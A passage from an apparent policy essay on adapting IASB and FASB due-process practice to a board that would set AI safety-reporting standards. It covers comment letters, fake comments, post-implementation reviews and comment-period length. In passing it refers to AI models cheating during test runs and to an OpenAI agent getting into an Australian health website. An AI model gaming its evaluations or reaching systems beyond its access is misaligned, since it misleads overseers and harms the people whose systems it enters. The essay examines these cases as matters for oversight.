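In the invented record, public bodies, insurers and customers sent only 15 letters between them, so the board would need to look for more users. FASB (2024) explains that investors' perspectives help its members evaluate how investors use information and when it directly affects their decisions. Interviews are good for this because the interviewer can ask an insurer that calls the three results "useful" what price it would have changed.

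Developers could fairly object that a board unhappy with its comment letters might seek out users who agree with it. The staff can prevent this by fixing the plan before the comment period closes. They might draw 40 names at random from lists of regulators, insurers, hospitals and business customers, ask everyone the same main questions, and publish how many declined. No complete list of users exists, so the sample would be imperfect, but the staff could not have picked people for their opinions. The staff should put users' answers in the same table as the letters and treat unsupported claims from users and developers the same way.

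Surveys reach more people than interviews do, but the board learns less about each person. Response rates can also be very low. When CFA Institute surveyed investment professionals in 2025, fewer than 1% responded. A short survey is most useful after the interviews, to check whether a problem that a few users described is common.

A further step is to pay for users to take part. Under a 2012 regulation, the EU helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, environmental interests, workers and small businesses when European bodies write technical standards. The consumer organisation ANEC and the environmental organisation ECOS, for example, send experts to the committees that draft the standards. At CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, these organisations can comment and argue but do not vote on the final text. Regular attendance may matter more than any single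 comment, since an expert who attends for years learns when decisions are really made.

Paying participants can distort what the board hears. An organisation that depends on grants may hesitate to criticise whoever awards them, and a professional consumer advocate may lose touch with consumers. In 1975, Congress authorised the US Federal Trade Commission to pay people who could not otherwise afford to take part in its rule-makings. Critics complained that most of the money went to groups that supported the agency's proposals, and Congress restricted the programme in 1980.

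An AI board should therefore let an independent panel award the grants, and the panel should choose recipients before they state a position on the draft. Fifteen grants of $20,000 would cost $300,000. In the earlier example, a single developer could reasonably spend five times as much on one comment.

### Fake and machine-written comments

In 2017 the FCC asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million. New York's Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million, many in real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under invented names.

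Language models have since made it easy to give each letter its own wording. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, rejected proposals to phase down sales of gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the emails came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered campaign platform, and that some of the supposed senders told the district's staff they had not written them. It is hard to know whether the emails changed any votes, because the proposals also had genuine opponents.

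A board that expects 200 letters can check for ones sent in other people's names with little effort, by asking each respondent to confirm by email and then contacting a random sample. Suppose 30 of the 90 people named on the form letters never agreed to send one. If the staff reach ten of the 90 at random, they have little more than a 1% chance of missing all 30. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies let people request the removal of comments falsely sent in their names. Someone with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a developer's employee, could prove their identity in confidence to one staff member.

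The board should not reject a letter because a machine helped to write it. A nurse who describes a real problem and has a chatbot tidy her English has given the board something useful, and software that claims to detect machine-written text is unreliable. Sorting letters by the reasons they give works better. If 90 letters make the same argument in different words, text-matching software will not connect them, but they will still fill only one row in the table.

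Invented evidence is a greater danger, because a language model can produce a convincing, dated account of an incident at a hospital that does not exist. The staff should confirm any factual account before the board relies on it. Only a few accounts will be important enough to change a standard, so this should not take long.

### What developers know

Developers may object that this approach leads a board to discount the people who know the subject best. Developers run the tests and keep the records, and a board that ignored them could require a figure that nobody can calculate or publish a method that makes models more dangerous. The insurers who tested the IASB's draft knew things about their own contracts that the IASB's staff could not have worked out.

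Grouping letters discounts repetition but not the reasons the letters give. A good argument from one developer gets the same consideration whether it arrives once or 91 times. It is harder to decide how far to believe a claim that the board cannot check, but a little arithmetic helps.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 30% chance that a requirement is unworkable. A developer that dislikes the requirement would call it unworkable 95% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Given its letter, the chance that the requirement really is unworkable is

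0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.34

The letter has raised the board's estimate of the probability that the requirement is unworkable from 30% to 34%. Six more letters from companies with the same interest would add very little, because those companies would probably have written them even if the requirement were workable. Suppose the developer instead sends test records of a kind it could produce in 60% of cases where a requirement is unworkable, but in only 5% of cases where it is workable. The same calculation, starting from 30%, gives 84%, so the developer's knowledge counts for a great deal when the developer shares evidence of it.

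The eighth developer, whose letters do not oppose the draft, is another useful source in the invented record. If it already reports cheating runs separately, the other seven can hardly claim that doing so is impossible, though they could still show that it is harder for them.

Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish. Independent evaluators could examine it under the arrangements for confidential logs in a field test and report their conclusions to the board. If a developer refuses to show the evidence even to them, the board can reject a claim about cost, because the worst result of a mistake is some wasted money. Wrongly rejecting a claim about danger could do lasting harm, so the board might instead suspend the disputed disclosure for a year and state publicly that nobody has verified the claim. The suspension should lapse unless the developer produces evidence. Without that limit,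 developers would have a reason to present their objections about cost as claims about danger.

### Redeliberating in public

At the IASB, the staff's summary of the comments helps the board choose the main topics for discussion or decide whether to continue with the project. The board then debates the proposals again in public and may hold round tables or do more fieldwork on a difficult point. Under its 2011 rules, FASB can also hold public forums with at least 30 days' notice. Anyone may ask to take part, and the public file includes either a transcript or a report of who took part and what they argued.

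When the IASB has settled the technical points, its staff assess whether the board can finish or needs to publish a second draft. If it can finish, they write the final text for the ballot. Drafting takes time even when nobody disagrees. WICPA's *FASB advances GAAP codification refresh* (2025) reports that FASB voted in July 2025 to proceed with more than 30 small revisions to its rules and asked its staff to draft them for a later vote. Bramwell's *FASB OKs Improvements to Accounting Standards Codification* (2025) reports that FASB issued an update of this kind on 17 December.

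If the ballot reveals an unresolved point, the IASB settles it in public by a simple majority, as it does with a draft, without restarting the ballot. This is sensible, but most outsiders have stopped watching by then. In the specimen requirement, somebody might notice at this stage that the board had let developers search a "random sample" of runs without saying how large. A 1% sample would make a very different rule from a 50% sample, and a developer that pays someone to follow the board would be ready to propose a size. An AI board should alert everyone who commented on a point before reopening it.

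### Giving reasons

FASB has to publish its reasons and a summary of the significant views it received. It also has a practical motive to do so, because it recognises that people accept its conclusions more readily when it shows that it considered their comments carefully.

A board can treat this step as a formality. It might write, "Some respondents said that three results would confuse readers. The board considered this view and confirmed its proposal." These sentences are true but give no reason for the decision. In a proper answer, the board would state the objection at its strongest, describe the evidence it had, and explain why the evidence did not persuade it. It might say, for example, that an insurer had described a real misreading, that users who saw only one figure made a worse mistake in the field test, and that the board had added an opening sentence to prevent the misreading.

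The IFRS Foundation does not treat the basis for conclusions as an integral part of the standard, and companies should be able to apply the standard without it. This discipline is useful when a board makes concessions. For example, if the board has agreed that developers may search a sample of runs, it must state this in the requirement itself, where users and auditors will look for it.

The IASB asks dissenting members to discuss only the matters that caused them to vote against the whole document. *Saying No in Standard Setting* examined the 163 Statements that FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 and found that more than half passed with at least one dissenting vote. Dissent was a normal part of American standard setting, and it did not stop companies from following the standards. A dissent is valuable to outsiders because its writer has seen the whole record and has no need to please the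 majority. If an AI board never produced a dissent, it might have drafted very well, but its trustees should also ask whether they had appointed people who all thought alike.

The IASB and ISSB publish a feedback statement with each new standard or major amendment, for readers who do not read the basis for conclusions. In April 2026 the IFRS Foundation published one on the 39 letters about its own Handbook, with columns for the proposal, the feedback and the response. Some respondents disliked the term "financial reporting" as a label for both financial statements and sustainability disclosures. The oversight committee kept the term because the boards' standards already use it and changing it would cause confusion. Others were worried about the procedure for a set of voluntary sustainability standards, in which a small group of ISSB members works out the details and the full board then ratifies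 them. The committee answered that making those standards compulsory would require the same procedure as any other IFRS standard.

Both answers give a reason that a critic can argue with. But the statement identifies commenters only as "some respondents" or "a very small number", so a reader who wants to check who said what has to go through all 39 letters. Adding the letter numbers would solve this.

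### When to publish a second draft

A final standard always differs from its draft, so a board needs a test for when to consult again. Under the IFRS Foundation's rules, the board asks whether it has made fundamental changes that respondents could not comment on because neither the draft nor its basis for conclusions discussed them. It also asks whether it would learn anything new by consulting again, and it may consider the harm a delay would do and any smaller consultations it has held since the first draft. A second draft is normally open for comment for at least 90 days.

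Until April 2026, the boards also had to give more weight to changes in recognition and measurement (what goes into the accounts and at what amount) than to changes in disclosure. The IFRS Foundation dropped this instruction because the ISSB writes only disclosure requirements. An AI board that copied the older text would have had an excuse to treat most of its changes as minor.

The invented table illustrates the test. The draft included a question about the definition of cheating, so a clearer definition with worked examples needs another trial but probably not another consultation. A minimum search is a new duty with a real cost, and developers have had no chance to comment on it, so the board should consult again.

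If the details of the search go to the regulator instead of into the public report, insurers and researchers lose information they would have had under the draft. This loss is easier to overlook because the change removes a duty and looks like a harmless concession. Insurers and researchers had no reason to defend the disclosure in their comments, since nobody had proposed removing it. Before a board decides against a second draft, it should ask who loses by each change and whether those people have commented on it.

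Consulting twice can be slow. FASB published its first draft on interim reporting in 2021. By December 2023 it was planning a second, according to FORVIS's *FASB Rethinks Interim Reporting* (2023). That draft came out in 2024, and FASB issued the standard in December 2025, four years after its first proposal, on a subject where companies already had rules.

Where no rules exist, such a delay suits anyone who would rather not report. A developer could hold back an objection until late and then argue that it raised a substantial new issue. An AI board can reduce this incentive to delay by issuing the settled parts and asking again only about the rest. For example, developers could start reporting three results while the board consulted on the minimum search. This works only if the parts make sense separately. Readers would have the three results in the meantime, though the results would be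 weaker for a year or so without a minimum search.

### Complaints about the procedure

Someone who thinks the IFRS Foundation's boards have broken their own rules can complain to the trustees' oversight committee. The Foundation posts the complaint on its website with the complainant's name and details, followed by a report that includes the technical staff's response. The committee considers both at a meeting that the chair or vice-chair of the board attends, and publishes its answer. If the board has not yet issued the standard, it cannot complete that phase of the project until the committee has dealt with the complaint. If the committee finds a breach, it asks the board to remedy it, either at once or through extra steps later. The full body of trustees settles any disagreement between the committee and the board.

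FASB's parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, introduced its current complaint form in April 2023, according to TSCPA's *Financial Accounting Foundation Enhances Stakeholder Feedback Procedures* (2023). Accounting Today's *FAF makes it easier to complain about FASB, GASB* says complainants must be reasonably specific and should ideally cite the by-law they think the board broke. They may stay anonymous, but the committee reviewing the complaint then cannot ask them questions. If the committee finds a failure, the trustees choose the remedy.

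The American rule on anonymity is better for AI. An evaluator that believes a board showed one developer the draft early may depend on that developer for access, and publishing the evaluator's name would be enough to stop it from speaking up. The committee can easily ask its questions through a confidential contact.

The people who hear complaints need to be independent of the parties as well as the board. FASB (1993) told the SEC that its trustees were predominantly senior executives from business and accounting firms. Even in 2023, a co-chair of the committee that hears complaints also led the American arm of PwC, one of the four largest audit firms. Such a person may judge fairly, but a hospital that suspected a board of favouring an AI developer would have little confidence in a committee led by another developer's chief executive.

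A breach of due process does not invalidate a standard that the IASB or ISSB has issued. If the oversight committee concludes that the breach did no harm, it may decide that no action is necessary. American agencies face a tougher rule, because a court can set aside a regulation they adopted without following the required procedure.

The Foundation has good reasons for leaving a standard in force after a breach of due process. Companies and investors may have relied on the standard for years, and if a breach could cancel it, a company that disliked it could search the record for a late paper or a missing summary. The drawback is that a board in a hurry knows its standard will survive. Even so, cancelling a standard would be a particularly poor remedy for AI, since it would free developers from the rule, perhaps because of a breach that had favoured them. A better remedy would keep the standard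 in force and require the board to consult again on the affected part within, say, six months. The overseers, not the board, should decide whether the breach was harmless.

Neither foundation lets people use these procedures to reopen a technical decision, but complaints about procedure are hard to separate from complaints about content. Lugo's *IFRS Interpretations Committee Decisions Came Under Fire from Two Organizations* describes a 2023 letter telling the IFRS oversight committee that published answers to questions about the standards risked eroding a principles-based system and placed an increasing burden on the people who had to keep up. That complaint is partly about content and partly about procedure, because the answers can affect what companies do without going through the full process for a new standard. According to Thomson Reuters' *Group Says Accounting Standard Setter Is Ignoring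 Investor Views*, an investor group argued that "simplification" had dominated FASB's agenda for seven years. The group could have made that argument even if FASB had followed every required step.

FASB's 2011 rules also allow anyone, including such critics, to ask the board in writing to re-examine any part of its standards, with reasons and a proposed solution. The board then considers whether it dealt adequately with the same information and reasoning when it wrote the standard, and whether later events justify another look. The board is judging its own work, so the request may fail. But an insurer whose evidence never appeared in the staff's table could point out the omission and ask for an answer without having to prove that anyone broke a rule.

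## Reviewing a standard after it has been used

A request to re-examine a standard depends on somebody noticing a problem and writing in. The IFRS Foundation's boards must also look for problems themselves by carrying out a post-implementation review of every new standard and major amendment.

### Two phases and two tests

The review normally begins within five years after companies first had to apply the standard. A board that wants to start later must tell the trustees' oversight committee why, and when it expects to begin.

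In the first phase, the board asks investors, preparers, auditors, regulators and national standard setters where the standard may not be working well. It uses their answers to set the review's scope, then publishes a request for information with its initial assessment and the reasons for its questions. The public normally has at least 120 days to reply, and the board needs the committee's approval to allow less.

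In the second phase, the board weighs the replies alongside its other research. According to the IFRS Foundation, the board may amend the standard, refer a question to the committee that interprets accounting standards, publish explanatory material or do nothing. It then drafts a summary of the matters raised, the actions it plans and its reasons. It can publish this summary once the oversight committee is satisfied with the review.

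A standard is "working as intended" if it passes two tests:

- The benefits to users are not significantly lower than the board expected.
- The costs of applying, auditing and enforcing it are not significantly greater than the board expected.

The board applies much the same tests to individual requirements when deciding whether to act. It can therefore find that a standard works overall and still change a part that costs too much.

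Both tests compare results with expectations, so they depend on the effects analysis that the board published with the standard. For a major standard, this analysis is a separate report. It covers how companies' reporting is expected to change, whether readers will be able to compare companies, the initial and yearly costs for preparers, and the cost of analysis for readers.

The board does not have to quantify the overall effect, and "significantly" has no numerical threshold. A board that predicted high costs therefore passes the cost test when costs turn out to be high, and one that predicted "greater transparency" passes the benefit test unless hardly anyone sees an improvement.

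### How FASB's reviews differ

FASB reviews only selected major standards, and it starts earlier. It monitors companies' progress from the day it issues a standard, evaluates costs and benefits after the standard takes effect, and reports its findings. It amended its revenue and leases standards while companies were still preparing to apply them. Early monitoring mainly shows whether companies can apply a standard, because investors don't yet have reports prepared under it.

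In the early 2010s, a team that reported to FASB's trustees and was separate from its standard-setting staff reviewed several of FASB's older standards. FASB now does these reviews itself.

The two boards have recently reviewed their leases standards at the same time and met twice to share findings. The feedback they received on small leases differed. Many members of the IASB's forum of standard setters wanted the IASB to improve its exemption for low-value items. One member, however, reported that people in FASB's review saw no need for such an exemption, because companies already ignored immaterial leases. The same member said that FASB's advisers on private companies were exploring a simpler method for them.

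### The leases review

The IASB's leases standard, IFRS 16, took effect in January 2019. Before then, a retail chain could rent hundreds of stores and report little debt, because most leases stayed off the balance sheet. Under IFRS 16, the chain records the value of its future rent as a liability and its right to use the stores as an asset.

To value the liability, the company needs a discount rate, which converts future payments into what they are worth today. Ten yearly payments of $100,000 are worth about $772,000 at a rate of 5% and $702,000 at 7%. When the terms of a lease change, the company may have to find a new rate and recalculate the liability.

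The IASB began its review in June 2024 and published its request for information on 17 June 2025. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Summary of the IASB's work undertaken and next steps* (2026), members and staff took part in 35 events, summarised 122 comment letters and reviewed academic research. They also used an AI model to study what 753 companies disclosed about their leases, and found that many spread the information over several notes. The staff then checked 125 of the companies by hand and found that most did not tell readers where else to look. This kind of evidence is valuable because it does not depend on what people choose to tell the board.

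The IFRS Foundation's *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026) reports that most respondents were positive about the standard overall, including most of the accounting firms and standard setters and many of the users. Many preparers were negative. They said that investors seldom asked them about leases, and that they themselves often reversed the effects of the standard when managing their businesses.

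Two credit-rating agencies disagreed about whether companies were designing contracts to avoid recording debt. One saw signs that more leases had variable payments, which companies can leave out of the liability, while the other saw far less of this than under the old rules. The staff concluded that the problem was not widespread, partly because few people had raised it. The small number of reports is weak evidence, since a company that designs its leases to avoid recording debt has no reason to tell the board.

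In the cost section of its effects analysis, the IASB predicted that companies would not often need to recalculate their lease liabilities. During the review, companies reported doing so more often than the IASB had expected, which the staff attributed to the pandemic and a more volatile world. The IASB had also assumed that companies would update their computer systems, but some still did much of the work by hand.

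Many of the respondents who discussed ongoing costs said these were higher than expected, and many of that group said they were significantly higher. The staff nevertheless concluded that the standard's overall costs were not significantly higher than expected, because the problems were limited to discount rates and recalculations. They also noted that the respondents who complained were "many" of those who discussed costs but only "some" of all respondents.

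The share of letters reporting a problem depends on whether the denominator is all letters or only those that discuss the subject. Suppose 60 of the 122 letters discussed ongoing costs and 20 called them significantly higher than expected. That is a third of the letters that discussed costs but only 16% of all letters. Using the 16% figure assumes that everyone who said nothing about costs had no complaint about them.

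On 21 July 2026 all 12 IASB members agreed that IFRS 16, the lease accounting standard, was working as intended. IFRS Foundation's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* lists the board's responses to complaints. The board will research cheaper ways to choose discount rates and recalculate lease liabilities, and clarify how a tenant accounts for rent that a landlord forgives. In a separate project on cash flows, it will consider requiring companies to show where each part of their lease payments appears. That month the IFRS Foundation (2026) said the board had yet to decide when the follow-up project would start.

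### The revenue review

The IASB and FASB developed their revenue standards together. The IASB's standard, IFRS 15, took effect in January 2018, and the board began reviewing it in September 2022. IAS Plus' *Post-implementation review of IFRS 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* records that almost all respondents thought the standard had achieved its objective. EFRAG based its response partly on interviews and other outreach to users and on an academic study it had supported.

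In July 2024 the IASB concluded that IFRS 15 was working as intended and planned no immediate changes. Disclosure Hub responded in its *Post-implementation review of IFRS 15* (2024), "we always knew it would be like this!"

The review did find some difficulties, including how a company decides whether it is the seller or only an agent. A website that takes $200 for a hotel room and keeps $30 reports revenue of $200 if it is the seller and $30 if it is an agent. The IFRS Foundation (2024) said the board would consider this question in its next agenda consultation, then planned for late 2025. That consultation has since been postponed and is due to end in 2028. Unless the board takes up the question earlier, it will decide whether to start work four years after the review ended.

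### Late, reliant on preparers and seldom followed by major change

Reviews drew more comment than any other topic when the IFRS Foundation consulted on its *Due Process Handbook*. Thirty of the 39 respondents discussed them, according to the Foundation's *Feedback summary* (2025). The draft would have dropped the rule that a review starts after two years of use, and had boards begin once they had enough information. Many respondents objected that this was too uncertain, and the Foundation responded with the five-year limit. But the limit applies only to when a review starts. The leases review took 25 months to reach a decision, so a review that began at the limit and took as long would leave a problem unresolved for seven years.

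Waiting does have an advantage, because a very early review would undervalue many good standards. A few respondents pointed out that evidence of benefits appears later than evidence of costs. Companies pay for new systems at the beginning, whereas investors may need several years of figures to see a trend.

But mistakes also become more expensive to correct. Suppose a simpler rule would save companies $10 million a year but deprive readers of information worth $8 million a year. Choosing it before companies build their systems yields a net gain of $2 million a year. If companies must later spend $15 million to change those systems, the switch takes seven and a half years to pay for itself. IASB staff made a similar argument for stability in the leases review, warning that changing how companies determine the length of a lease would disrupt practice for every tenant. The argument is sound,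 but it grows stronger the longer a board waits to review a standard.

The staff reply that boards don't wait for a review to fix urgent problems. Boards can form a group of experts to discuss early questions, issue interpretations, or amend a standard before it takes effect. A review has the broader purpose of judging whether the standard works, and the IFRS Foundation's *Finalising the amendments* (2026) stresses that a review is not a project to write new rules.

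As in field tests, the evidence on costs comes mainly from the companies that bear them. In 2025 the UK Endorsement Board, which endorses the IASB's standards for British companies, asked preparers about the ongoing costs and benefits of lease accounting. Its *Preparer survey on the ongoing operational costs and benefits* says the questions should take about ten minutes, which is enough time to record an impression but not to add up a year's work. Trade groups also write in. *Ten Years On, How Is IFRS 16 Looking?* (2026), from the leasing industry group Leaseurope, says the costs of introducing the standard for leased equipment and vehicles were probably out of proportion to the benefits. The leasing industry has a commercial interest in easier accounting for its customers. Leaseurope may still be right, but the IASB would need records of actual spending to know.

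A few respondents to the Handbook consultation said the results of reviews did not reflect the work people put into them, and one thought the criteria for action set a high bar and were designed to avoid changing standards. The Foundation removed wording that suggested a board would look only for "fatal flaws". But four months after recommending that change, the Foundation's staff supported their favourable verdict on the leases standard partly by saying it had no fatal flaws.

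The IASB's two favourable verdicts may mean that the standards work, as most should if a board consults well, or that the IASB reviewed them leniently. Nobody can tell which from tests without numbers. Two respondents raised a related worry, that a board which judges a standard against its own predictions is reviewing itself. They suggested giving the reviews to another body, but the Foundation left them with the boards.

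### Expectations that an AI standard could fail to meet

An AI board could avoid much of this trouble by putting numbers in its effects analysis. For example, a hypothetical standard might require developers to say whether each model crossed a stated risk threshold, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. The board would expect outside readers to be able to tell from the reports which models crossed it. The figures in this example are invented.

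Before the standard takes effect, an independent reviewer collects 20 existing safety reports and gives them to 30 readers, including regulators, insurers and hospital buyers. For each report, the readers say whether the model crossed the developer's threshold, or that they can't tell. Auditors who have seen the developers' records supply the correct answers, and 55% of the readers' answers match them.

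The board publishes this baseline with the standard, along with its prediction that readers will get 85% right at the review. It also states that any result below 75% will count as significantly lower than expected. At the review, new readers with new reports get 70% right. This is an improvement of 15 points, half of the 30 the board predicted, so the board cannot say the standard is working as intended. Without the baseline, the board might have considered 70% a success.

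The board can also use the wrong answers to choose a remedy. If readers disagree with one another about what a report means, the board should change how developers present the result. If readers agree but the auditors' records show something else, the report is misleading and better presentation won't help, so the board has to look at its definitions or at enforcement.

A developer could defeat this test by setting its threshold so high that no model crosses it. Readers would soon learn to answer "no" every time and would score 100%. This is a real risk because California's law lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The reviewer should record every change to a threshold and ask independent evaluators to apply one common threshold to all the models.

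### Checking reports against later events

A clear report can still be wrong, so the reviewer also needs to compare it with what happened after publication. Incidents are the most obvious source of evidence. When an OpenAI agent got into the Australian health website, for example, a reviewer could have asked whether the company's latest report gave readers any reason to expect it.

Hindsight makes this comparison difficult. Suppose reports warned of the relevant danger before 12 of 20 incidents, or 60%, but the same reports warned of 40 out of 50 possible kinds of failure. If incidents were spread at random across the 50 kinds, such long lists would have covered about 80% of them, so 60% is a poor result. A better test is to give the report to readers who have not heard of the incident, ask them to name the five most likely failures, and check whether the real one is among them.

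The number of incidents is a poor measure of a reporting standard's success. It may rise after the standard takes effect because companies have started to disclose incidents they used to keep quiet. It may also stay low because a developer's safeguards worked, even if its report was useless. One incident that a developer judged unlikely in its report does not prove the report wrong, but if events that developers give a 1% chance happen 10% of the time, their estimates are too low.

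Independent tests can check a report before anything goes wrong. The reviewer could pick models at random and pay evaluators to repeat the tests in the developers' reports. For the specimen requirement on cheating, the evaluators would recalculate all three time horizons and check whether each differed from the published figure by more than users said they could tolerate. They need the version of the model that the developer tested, because the public version may have extra safeguards or later changes that could explain a different result.

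Audits check only whether the developer's records support its statements. A reviewer could use the results of Illinois' annual audits if auditors published how many statements they checked and how many the records did not support. A report can pass an audit and still omit an important test, so a clean audit should not outweigh a failed independent test.

### Which data must come from developers

Some of this evidence exists only inside the companies, but a reviewer could gather much of it without their help.

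| Question for the review | What developers would have to supply | What others could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Can readers understand the reports? | Nothing beyond the published reports | Answers from paid readers |
| Were the statements about thresholds true? | Test logs and the version of the model they tested | Tests of public versions and of models that anyone can download |
| Did the reports warn of later failures? | Records of internal incidents and near misses | Court files, regulators' records and accounts from people affected |
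| Did the reports change decisions? | Nothing | Insurers' pricing files, hospitals' purchasing records and interviews |
| What did compliance cost? | Time records and invoices | The hours that independent evaluators need for the same work |

Assessing the standard's benefits is the part of the review that depends least on developers, provided that users of the reports keep records. An insurer that raises a price after reading a report should note the reason that day, because it will struggle to reconstruct its reasoning years later. The board could pay a small panel of users to keep such a log from the start.

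Costs are harder to establish from outside. Evaluators can show how long it takes to search a set of logs for cheating, but not what a developer spent on legal advice or on changing its internal systems. The board should ask developers to record their time as they work and have an auditor check a sample of the records. It can then compare them with the hours that teams logged in the field test. If a developer reports five times as many hours, its model may be more complicated, or it may be counting safety tests that it would have run anyway, which should not be included in the cost of reporting.

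The standard must require developers to keep test logs, tested versions of models and incident records until the review is over. A board that asks for them only when the review begins may find that some no longer exist. A custodian could hold the most sensitive material, as in the field test. The reviewer should name any record that a developer refuses to supply.

The board's overseers should appoint the reviewer, who should have had no part in writing the standard and should take no money from a developer. FASB's early reviews are a precedent for separating the reviewing of a standard from the writing of it. The board would still decide what to do with the findings. If the standard misses a target, the board should have to vote in public, by a fixed date, on whether to amend, withdraw or keep it, and to publish its reasons. A missed target should not change the standard automatically, since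 the target may have been unrealistic or the remedy too costly.

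## Fitting the steps to a subject that changes within months

The IFRS Foundation's boards may wait five years before they begin reviewing a standard. By then, few of the AI models in the first safety reports would still be in use. The steps before a standard takes effect are also slow, and an AI board would have to decide which it could safely shorten.

### How long a standard takes

The IASB normally allows at least 120 days for comments on a discussion paper and another 120 on an exposure draft, or 240 in all. A second draft normally adds at least 90, for a total of 330. These totals exclude the time the board needs for research, debate and drafting.

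Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index of their capabilities. Its researcher Jaeho Lee measured how long each leading model kept the highest score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about five times in 240 days and nearly seven times in 330 days.

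A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, so these counts could overstate how quickly a rule goes out of date. But Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about nine points in 240 days. That is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025. Measures also become outdated. METR already considers none of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, so a standard tied to that measure might need amending before anyone had applied it.

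Accounting projects usually take far longer than their comment periods.

| Project | Start | First public consultation | Standard issued | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASB, revenue | 2002 | December 2008 | May 2014 | January 2018 | Over 15 years |
| IASB, leases | July 2006 | March 2009 | January 2016 | January 2019 | 12½ years |
| FASB, funds' restricted shares | May 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | Financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 | 19 months |

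The leases project had three consultations of 120 days each, which together took up about 8% of the twelve and a half years. The boards spent most of the rest on research, debate and redrafting, and companies then had three years to prepare.

A board that needs to work faster should therefore try to save time elsewhere before it shortens the comment periods. It could meet every week and run its field test while the draft is open for comment. It could also give developers months instead of years to prepare, since only a handful of companies would be involved and they would not be switching from an existing common standard. Outsiders who follow the board part-time would be most at risk from the faster pace, so the board would still have to publish its papers well before each meeting.

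### What the IASB skipped in October 2008

In 2008, the IASB changed its rules for banks' accounts under pressure from the EU, without asking for public comment. Banks held many securities for trading and reported them at market value, so falling prices reduced their profits. American rules let companies move such securities into a category based on cost in rare circumstances, but the IASB's rules did not, and European banks complained that this put them at a disadvantage.

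The IASB said on 3 October that it would speed up its response. On 7 October, EU finance ministers asked for equal treatment in time for third-quarter accounts, according to a European Commission statement reposted by Mondo Visione (2008). Two days later the board's chairman, Sir David Tweedie, met its trustees in Beijing. An observer's notes in IAS Plus' *Meeting of the IASC Foundation Trustees* (2008) record that he described a "very fast track" project, possibly with a one-week comment period. The trustees announced their unanimous support for the plan in *Trustees support IASB's accelerated steps on the credit crisis* (2008), published by the IASC Foundation (now the IFRS Foundation). On 13 October the board issued the amendment without an exposure draft or a comment period.

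IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39* reports that Tweedie called the immediate issue political during the board's debate. The members voted 11 to 2 to bypass due process, and one of them objected to both the bypass and the content of the change.

One member pointed out that American companies seldom reclassified securities because they then faced less attractive rules on recording later losses. The IASB copied the American permission to reclassify but not those rules, although members recognised that this would not put companies on equal terms with American ones, which was the reason for acting.

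The board then backdated the change to 1 July. Suppose a bank held a bond worth €100 on 1 July and €80 in October. It could reclassify the bond at the July value and keep the €20 fall out of its profit, without reclassifying any bond that had gained value. A member worried about this use of hindsight and proposed a disclosure to expose it, but the staff thought the amendment already covered the point.

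Tweedie explained the haste to a British parliamentary committee that November. Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008) reports that he said the EU had threatened to remove part of the standard itself, which would have derailed the effort to bring American and international rules together. He had considered resigning. In the IASC Foundation's *Meeting the Public Accountability Challenge* (2009), the trustees gave a similar reason and argued that the IASB's version, unlike other proposals, gave investors clear disclosures. This defence is reasonable because an EU rewrite might have left investors with less information.

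But the concession didn't end the pressure. IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) reports that by 29 October the Commission had asked for three more changes to be made in time for year-end accounts. In November the IASB had to issue another amendment to clarify the first one's effective date. Compliance Week reports that Tweedie acknowledged the episode had undermined the board's independence.

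The audit firm Mazars found in *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* that eleven of twelve European banks had used the change to reclassify assets and so avoided losses of €13.5 billion. In a wider group of 219 European banks, about a third used the amendment extensively.

In 2010 the trustees added an emergency procedure to their constitution. *IASB announces new governance procedures* (Accountancy Age, 2010) linked the change to the events of 2008. At least 75% of the trustees must approve the procedure's use. That threshold would not have stopped the 2008 amendment, since the trustees were unanimous. The current requirement for some comment period might have helped more, because even in a week an auditor could have asked about the effective date, or an analyst about hindsight.

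The IASB did consult on another urgent matter that same month, disclosures about financial instruments. It published a draft, took comments and issued the final amendment in March 2009, about five months later. It could have treated reclassification the same way, but the change would then have come too late for banks' third-quarter accounts.

### Shorter comment periods

A first AI reporting standard would be urgent but broad, so it would not qualify for the 30-day comment period that the IFRS Foundation allows for drafts that are both narrow and urgent. The Foundation has a more flexible rule for its taxonomies, the digital labels that let computers read company reports. Proposed taxonomy changes normally get 60 days, but either narrowness or urgency can justify 30. A narrow change needs no approval from the oversight committee, but an urgent, broad one does. An AI board would do better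 to copy the taxonomy rule, because it requires outside approval for the changes that matter most.

Cutting the comment period from 120 days to 30 saves less time than avoiding two changes of leader. In 30 days the volunteer nurse would have only 17 of the 40 hours she needs to respond, while a developer could meet the deadline by assigning more staff. Shortening the period is therefore not worthwhile unless the board also reduces the work of responding, for instance by paying users to answer a few questions about their own decisions.

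### Skipping the discussion paper

Leaving out the discussion paper saves at least 120 days, plus the time needed to write it and debate the replies. The IASB did this in 2008 for two projects on assets and liabilities that banks kept off their balance sheets. That December, it published the draft on consolidation, the rules on whose accounts must include a related company. The final standard came out in May 2011 and took effect in January 2013.

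The other project, on when a company may remove an asset from its balance sheet, went worse. The board published a draft in March 2009, drew strong criticism for its model and in 2010 settled for extra disclosures. A discussion paper might have brought out those objections before the board committed to a full draft. Two projects can't prove that, but they show that going straight to a draft doesn't guarantee a quick standard.

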